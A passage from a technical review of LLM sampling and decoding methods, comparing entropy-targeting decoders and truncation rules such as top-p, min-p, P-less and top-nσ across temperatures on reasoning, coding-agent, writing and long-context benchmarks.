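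Ahmed and Singh use held-out text or the output of a larger model as a reference for choosing α. They look for the value at which the average future entropy of the decoder's choices matches that of the reference. In theory, this value also minimizes the surprisal of the reference text. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged, so the best α can't give higher surprisal than the original model.

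Calculating future entropy for every token in the vocabulary would take far too much compute. EPIC instead adds random noise to the logits so that picking the token with the highest total is equivalent to ordinary sampling. It then calculates future entropy only for tokens that could still have the highest total. Ahmed and Singh estimate that there are about four of these per step.

### What EPIC's results show

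Ahmed and Singh generated text at a range of settings and compared its mean entropy with the reference value. EPIC stayed close to the reference throughout, while top-p, top-k and min-p missed it systematically even after tuning. This is expected, since Ahmed and Singh designed EPIC to match the reference and the other rules only remove unlikely tokens.

Matching the average also doesn't rule out loops. Ahmed and Singh say EPIC makes both low-entropy repetition and high-entropy nonsense less likely, but for any given α, the formula favors either lower or higher future entropy, never a middle value. When α is positive, a token that leads into an established loop gets the largest boost because the text after it has almost no entropy, and looking four tokens ahead can't distinguish that loop from a routine equation.

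On a random subset of GSM8K, EPIC solved 85.4 percent of the problems, compared with 79.3 percent for greedy decoding, 75.6 percent for the best min-p setting, and 74.4 percent for top-p. These percentages are all consistent with a subset of 82 problems, in which case EPIC's lead over greedy decoding would be five problems. Even if EPIC solved every problem that greedy decoding did and five more, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. The result is promising but needs a larger test, preferably with long reasoning traces.

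The evidence for writing is somewhat broader. With ChatGPT-5 as the judge, EPIC's stories beat min-p's 58 percent of the time, and its news summaries beat min-p's 56 percent of the time. The best other methods reached 54 percent for stories and 52 percent for summaries.

### Can one target suit a reasoning trace?

About half the tokens in a normal trace have near-zero entropy. Holding every position near the average entropy would therefore add randomness where the next token is obvious, such as when it finishes a word, and remove it where several continuations are reasonable.

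Mirostat lets surprisal vary from token to token, but its correction works badly on reasoning text. The recommended target of 3 bits (2.08 nats) is far above the typical average for reasoning. In *iGRPO* (2026), R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a mean entropy of 0.42 to 0.44 nats after further reinforcement learning. Mirostat can only remove tokens, so it couldn't raise the average to the target. Its cut-off would keep rising until it excluded almost nothing, and the result would be ordinary sampling.

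A lower target causes a different problem. The cut-off reflects the preceding text and may not suit the current position. If the target is 0.6 bits and η is 0.1, the cut-off starts at 1.2 bits and keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 44 percent. After 100 nearly certain tokens, perhaps in a copied equation, it has risen to 7.2 bits and keeps tokens with a probability as low as 0.7 percent. The decoder is most permissive after a long stretch of routine text, where an unlikely token is probably a mistake. Two forks in a row have the opposite effect, because a surprising choice at the first makes the decoder stricter at the second.

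A looser cut-off wouldn't end an established loop, because by then the sampler is almost certain to draw the repeating token. Mirostat could help before the loop is established, but so could ordinary sampling.

The right average also varies between models and tasks. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, point out that Mirostat's target needs tuning for both. Problem difficulty matters too, since Scalena and colleagues found that higher entropy peaks went with lower success rates. A single target could therefore restrict exploration on hard problems or add needless randomness to easy ones, depending on which it was based on. Lee and colleagues found that some steps are much more uncertain than others even within a single trace.

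A target is easiest to justify when it applies to the average over many outputs, as in EPIC, and individual tokens can vary. This could correct a model whose text is consistently too random or too predictable for a given task. But it requires a suitable reference, and human prose is probably a poor one for a model trained to write long mathematical solutions. Correct traces from similar problems would be better. Even then, a confident wrong answer could have the same average entropy as a right one.

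Rules that adjust at each position suit reasoning better than a fixed target, though they can still be too strict at forks. Tan, Wu and Howard's p-less rule keeps only tokens whose probability is at least the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. At a fork between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the threshold is 0.52, so the decoder always takes the more likely branch, much as Top-H does.

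Other decoders use entropy to decide where to search instead of how much randomness to allow. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) proposes decoding easy tokens almost greedily and exploring more continuations at uncertain ones. *Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) branches only where the model is uncertain, and reports better pass@k than independent sampling. Neither approach needs a target for the whole trace, but both will spend some of the extra search on branches that differ only in wording.

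## Twenty-nine models at rising temperature

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, compared truncation rules on 29 open-weight models with 1 to 122 billion parameters. Their tests covered coding agents, competition mathematics, long-form writing and long-document reading. The choice of rule made little difference at temperature 1, but at temperature 2 it often determined whether a model could do the task at all.

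### Three rules and their candidate sets

Besides top-k, top-p and Top-H, the study tested min-p, P-less and top-nσ:

- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the leading token's probability. The fraction was usually 0.1.
- P-less uses Σ p(w)² as the minimum probability. This sum is also the chance that two independent draws from the distribution pick the same token.
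- Top-nσ works on the logits. It keeps every token with z(v) ≥ z(max) − nσ, where z(max) is the highest logit and σ is the standard deviation of all the logits at that position. The main tests used n = 1.

Top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature, so temperature changes only their probabilities. A temperature of T divides each logit by T, so the highest logit becomes z(max)/T and the standard deviation becomes σ/T. The condition for keeping a token v is then z(v)/T ≥ z(max)/T − nσ/T, and multiplying both sides by T gives the original condition, z(v) ≥ z(max) − nσ.

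Min-p's candidate set does grow with temperature. The ratio of a token's probability to the leading token's is exp((z(v) − z(max))/T), so a fraction of 0.1 keeps every token whose logit z(v) is within T × ln 10 of the highest. That margin is 2.3 at temperature 1 and 4.6 at temperature 2.

Tan and colleagues show that the P-less threshold is always at least exp(−H), where H is the entropy after temperature scaling. Every kept token has at least that probability, and probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so P-less keeps at most exp(H) tokens, the effective number of choices. A higher temperature raises H and loosens this limit.

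Roush and colleagues logged the size of the candidate set at every step while ten models wrote long stories. They applied temperature before truncation, as vLLM and most other programs for running models do. The table gives the median number of tokens kept.

| Rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 | Steps with one candidate at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 0% |
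| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 | 41,508 | 89,581 | 46% |
| Top-H, α = 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 54 | 62% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 59% |
| P-less | 1 | 1 | 21 | 93% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 52% |

At temperature 2, min-p and P-less occasionally kept thousands of tokens, far more than their medians. At temperature 1, P-less kept only one token at 93 percent of steps, which makes it almost greedy.

### Equal entropy, different candidates

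Entropy alone doesn't determine how many tokens a sampler keeps. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50 percent at one position. At another, one token has 95.6 percent and 100,000 others share the remaining 4.4 percent evenly. Both positions have an entropy of about 0.69 nats.

At temperature 2, the first position doesn't change, because the two tokens are still equally likely. At the second position, the leading token falls to 1.5 percent and the other 100,000 tokens rise to 98.5 percent combined. Top-p at 0.9 keeps about 90,000 tokens, while min-p at 0.1 keeps only the leading token.

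The sampling rules diverge in the same way at a real step from a Llama-3.1-8B story. The model's entropy at temperature 1 was 1.43 nats, or about 4.2 effective choices. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens kept by top-p from 4 to 51,845 and by min-p from 4 to 8, while top-nσ kept the same 3.

Token entropy at temperature 1 therefore measures how widely the model spreads probability across tokens, but not which tokens the sampler could have drawn. This distinction also makes it harder to interpret experiments that raise one model's temperature until its mean entropy matches another's, because much of the added entropy may come from unlikely tokens.

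### Coding agents at temperature 2

The differences were largest on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent tries to resolve a real GitHub issue and the repository's tests check its patch. The table shows the percentage of 100 issues that Qwen3.5-9B resolved.

| Rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k | 37 | 3 | 0 |
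| Top-p | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-H | 33 | 25 | 0 |
| Min-p | 35 | 50 | 16 |
| P-less | 33 | 49 | 50 |
| Top-nσ | 36 | 45 | 51 |

The agents failed because they could no longer write valid commands. A single stray character can make a shell command unusable. Across three Qwen3.5 models at temperature 1.5, top-k agents wrote 15 malformed commands per episode and top-p agents 6.6, compared with 0.08 for top-nσ agents. At temperature 2, episodes with the failing sampling rules ended after three to nine steps.

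Roush and colleagues preregistered a test on 100 new issues, and it did not confirm that a higher temperature can help an agent, despite the earlier rise from 36 to 51 percent with top-nσ. With top-nσ, Qwen3.5-9B resolved 46 percent of the new issues at both temperatures. The 27-billion-parameter model went from 56 to 62 percent, and a 35-billion-parameter model went from 56 to 53. With top-p, none of the three models resolved any of the new issues at temperature 2.

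Gemma-4-31B was an exception. At temperature 1.5, it resolved 49 to 55 percent of the new issues under every rule, including top-p. In a separate writing test at that temperature, top-p kept a median of one token per step for Gemma, compared with at least 28,000 for three other models. Roush and colleagues suspect that the way Gemma limits its logits keeps the distribution concentrated, but they didn't test this. This supports their main explanation, since top-p did no harm when the candidate set stayed small.

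Some of the researchers had a stake in the comparison. Roush, Nguyen and Shwartz-Ziv helped devise min-p, and Thoughtworks, which funded the study, employs the researchers who developed P-less. Min-p has also drawn criticism before. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, a separate study by Francesco La Rosa, cites a 2025 reanalysis in which min-p's gains were no longer distinguishable from those of other rules when every rule received the same amount of tuning.

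These interests are unlikely to explain the main result, because the most stable rule, top-nσ, came from another group and the repositories' tests don't depend on anyone's judgment. Tuning doesn't seem to explain it either. Roush and colleagues tried 22 settings on eight models, and every top-p setting produced nearly unreadable stories by temperature 1.6.

### Competition mathematics at 1.3

Long reasoning traces broke down at temperatures below 2. Six models each answered 123 problems twice, using up to about 32,000 tokens per response. The problems came from the 2025 and 2026 AIME and HMMT competitions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

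| Rule | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 42.4 | 37.5 | 27.4 |
| Top-H | 33.2 | 38.6 | 40.8 |
| Min-p | 41.7 | 41.8 | 36.0 |
| P-less | 31.2 | 33.1 | 37.5 |
| Top-nσ | 41.2 | 39.6 | 40.2 |

Top-p lost 10 points between temperatures 1 and 1.3, while top-nσ hardly changed. But top-p at temperature 0.6 had the best score in the table, so higher temperatures brought no gain in single-attempt accuracy, even with top-nσ.

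The table also shows that a candidate set can be too small. At temperature 0.6, P-less scored 31.2 percent, close to the 30.6 percent of greedy decoding, and it improved as the temperature rose. A low temperature sharpens the distribution, so P-less was probably almost always choosing the most likely token. At least half of the greedy traces ended in loops, which low temperatures commonly cause.

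On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.8-27B scored between 61 and 64 percent under every rule at temperatures 0.6 and 1. At 1.3, its score fell to 51 percent under top-p and stayed at about 63 percent under the other four.

### Does the number of candidates cause the damage?

In the test of 22 settings, the models wrote stories of about 8,000 tokens at seven temperatures from 0.7 to 3, and gpt-oss-120b rated them. Across 133 combinations of setting and temperature, Roush and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.77 between the typical number of tokens kept per step and the rating. No combination that kept more than about 100 tokens per step produced usable text.

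This correlation overstates the role of set size, because raising the temperature both adds candidates and flattens the probabilities among them. The data also leave out top-nσ with n = 1, 2 and 3 because of a labeling error in the analysis. Those combinations would have been especially useful, since their candidate sets stay the same as temperature rises.

A second experiment separates the two effects by choosing the candidate set at temperature 1 and then applying the higher temperature within it, so the set can't grow. The table shows mean ratings out of 10 for four models.

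| Rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 applied first | Temperature 2 applied last | Temperature 3 applied last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Top-k | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Top-H | 4.2 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Min-p | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| P-less | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

Changing the order fully restored quality for Top-H, min-p and P-less. Flatter probabilities are therefore harmless when all the candidate tokens are reasonable. The order made no difference for top-k, which keeps the same 50 or so tokens either way.

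Sampling can also fail without the candidate set growing. Top-k's rating fell from 4.8 to 1.4 with a constant number of candidates, because raising the temperature moved probability to the poor tokens among them. Top-p recovered only partly for a similar reason. Its candidate set at temperature 1 had a median of two tokens but a mean of 73, so it already included many unlikely tokens at uncertain steps. The total probability of poor tokens causes the damage, and set size is a rough guide to it.

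The order matters much less at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa tested both orders for top-p and min-p at temperatures of 0.7 and 1, and accuracy changed by at most 4 points. At a temperature of 1 the two orders are mathematically identical, so any difference there is noise.

### Small errors over a long trace

A rare sampling error matters more in a long trace because it has more chances to occur. If a sampler draws a harmful token once in 10,000 steps on average, the chance of drawing none is 98 percent in a 200-token answer but only 14 percent in a 20,000-token trace. Models can recover from some errors, but Roush and colleagues think that each error makes further ones more likely.

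La Rosa's results fit this account. Three models tested at temperatures up to 2 all collapsed at lower temperatures on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, and their answers to MMLU-Pro were about twice as long. The tasks also differ in other ways, so length may not be the only reason.

A further experiment by Roush and colleagues bears on when near-zero entropy is a problem. Top-nσ had kept text coherent at temperature 2, but when models had to continue stories for 16,000 tokens, about 75 percent of the stories still ended in loops. The researchers then changed the rule to always keep at least two candidate tokens. The share ending in loops fell to 2 percent, and the quality rating stayed about the same.

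The same change hurt coding agents, whose success rates dropped to 42 and 22 percent. At temperature 2, malformed commands rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per episode. If the second token has a millionth of the leading token's probability at temperature 1, it has a thousandth at temperature 2, so over thousands of draws the sampler will pick several tokens this unlikely. These tokens give the model a way out of the loop in a repetitive story, but they are mistakes in a command that must be exact, even though the model's near-certainty looks the same in both cases.

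Long inputs can also make a model less certain. In another test, Roush and colleagues hid 16 key-value pairs in novels and asked for each value. As the input grew from 8,000 to a million tokens, the entropy of the first answer token under greedy decoding rose from 0.02 to 0.37 nats. If only two tokens were possible, that would mean the probability of the likelier one fell from about 99.7 percent to about 88 percent.

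At temperature 1, all the rules retrieved about the same share of values at every length. At temperature 1.5 and a length of one million tokens, P-less retrieved 78 percent of the values, top-nσ 75 percent, min-p 73 percent and top-p 59 percent. Roush and colleagues suggest that the model's added uncertainty led to wrong digits under top-p.

When models instead continued novels from points between 2,000 and 128,000 tokens in, the quality gap between the rules showed no trend with depth. Entropy rose with depth in two Qwen3.5 models but fell in Llama-3.1-8B, from 2.91 to 1.66 nats. A longer input may make the choice of rule more important mainly in tasks like retrieval, where the model must find one exact detail.

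### Ordinary temperatures

Average accuracy tends to change little within the usual temperature range of 0.6 to 1. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Qwen3-8B trained on its own solutions. Across three years of AIME and one HMMT competition, the model averaged 64.4 percent at temperature 0.6, 64.3 at 0.8, 66.0 at 1 and 65.4 at 1.2. The paper's main evaluation used top-p at 0.8. If the temperature test did too, this stricter cutoff may help explain why accuracy held up at 1.2.

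Small differences can still affect a comparison between two models. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B with a version trained by a similar method. The original averaged 34.0 percent at temperature 0.6 and 38.1 percent at temperature 1, while the trained version averaged 35.3 and 36.7 percent. Training therefore appears to have helped by 1.3 points at the lower temperature and hurt by 1.4 points at the higher one.

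Even temperature 0 can be harmless when a token limit leaves a model little time to loop. In *LoOPSD* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K questions after at most 400 tokens of thinking. At temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, the smaller model scored between 41.6 and 43.0 percent and the larger one between 73.6 and 75.9 percent. Greedy decoding did much worse in the competition results of Roush and colleagues, where traces could run to 32,000 tokens.

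The effect also depends on the model and on whether it reasons first. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports results on engineering problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. Two Gemma 4 models barely changed, while the other models declined when they answered without reasoning. gpt-oss-20b improved as temperature rose when reasoning was on.

This stability can end quickly as temperature rises. La Rosa's study tested 13 models without extended thinking on 50 questions from each of two benchmarks. As temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points, but Hermes-3-8B, which another developer trained from the same base model, lost 19.

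In the six fragile models, far more responses ran to the token limit or never gave an answer, but the share of all responses that stated a wrong answer did not rise. Truncation recovered most of the lost accuracy at temperature 1.3, but it brought no clear gain in models that had kept their accuracy.

### Choosing a temperature from the entropy curve

If text collapses above a certain temperature, its entropy might show what that temperature is. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) uses this idea to choose a temperature without any correct answers to check against. Its method, TURN, is for users who sample many responses and then take a majority vote or pick the best one.

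TURN generates sample responses at temperatures 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and computes the mean token entropy at each. It then looks for the temperature at which the logarithm of entropy changes from concave to convex. In practice, this is where the percentage growth in entropy stops shrinking and starts to increase.

| Temperature | Mean entropy (nats) | Ratio to the previous entropy |
|---|---|---|
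| 0.4 | 0.20 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.345 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.54 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 2.00 |

The ratio shrinks as the temperature rises to 0.8 and then jumps, so TURN uses 0.8 for majority voting. When the user will pick the best response, it adds 0.1, because only one response has to be right.

A higher temperature flattens every distribution, so some rise in entropy is inevitable. To test whether this explains the jump, Du and colleagues kept the greedily decoded text fixed and recomputed its entropy at higher temperatures. The entropy stayed low, so the jump comes mostly from the change in the text. The model is much less certain after it has written something odd.

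They illustrate this with a simple simulation. At each step, the model has probability p of writing an improper token. After an improper token, p rises to 1 − (1 − p)², and after a proper one it falls to p², but never below its starting value. If p starts at 1 percent, one error raises it to 2 percent and the next proper token returns it to 1 percent. If it starts at 30 percent, one error raises it to 51 percent and a second to 76 percent, so recovery becomes unlikely.

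Temperature sets the starting error rate. The simulation has 10 proper tokens and 30,000 improper ones, whose logits are about 10 lower. If all the proper tokens have equal logits, the starting error rate is 0.2 percent at temperature 0.7, 12 percent at 1 and 58 percent at 1.3. A moderate change in temperature can therefore take the model from rare, recoverable errors to persistent nonsense.

Du and colleagues tested TURN on 13 models for competition mathematics and 13 for programming. They counted its choice of temperature as a success if accuracy was within 2 points of the accuracy at the best temperature. TURN succeeded for 12 models in mathematics and 11 in programming.

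A fixed temperature did about as well by this measure. According to the ranges Du and colleagues report, 0.7 would also have succeeded for 12 of the 13 models in mathematics, and 0.9 for 12 of 13 in programming. TURN's average accuracy was still about half a point higher than that of the best fixed temperature for each task. Its main advantage is that the user doesn't need to know beforehand which fixed temperature suits the task.

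The tests used models of up to 9 billion parameters and responses of at most 1,024 tokens. No later study seems to have tried TURN on long reasoning traces, where errors can accumulate over more tokens and the best temperature might be lower. The turning point probably depends on the truncation rule, since a rule that excludes unlikely tokens at every temperature would delay or prevent the jump in entropy.

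Later work has studied related warning signs. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) compares the entropy of a correct answer at temperature 0 with the temperature at which the model starts getting that answer wrong. La Rosa counts the responses that reach the token limit or lack the requested final sentence, and measures how that count changes between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3. This requires no token probabilities. The change separated fragile from robust models in every run, including for four models tested after La Rosa had fixed the criterion.

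The number of responses that reach the limit at a single temperature is less informative. In a sample of these responses from Llama-3.1-8B, an AI model judged all those from temperature 0.7 to be coherent text that was cut off, and all those from 1.3 to be nonsense.
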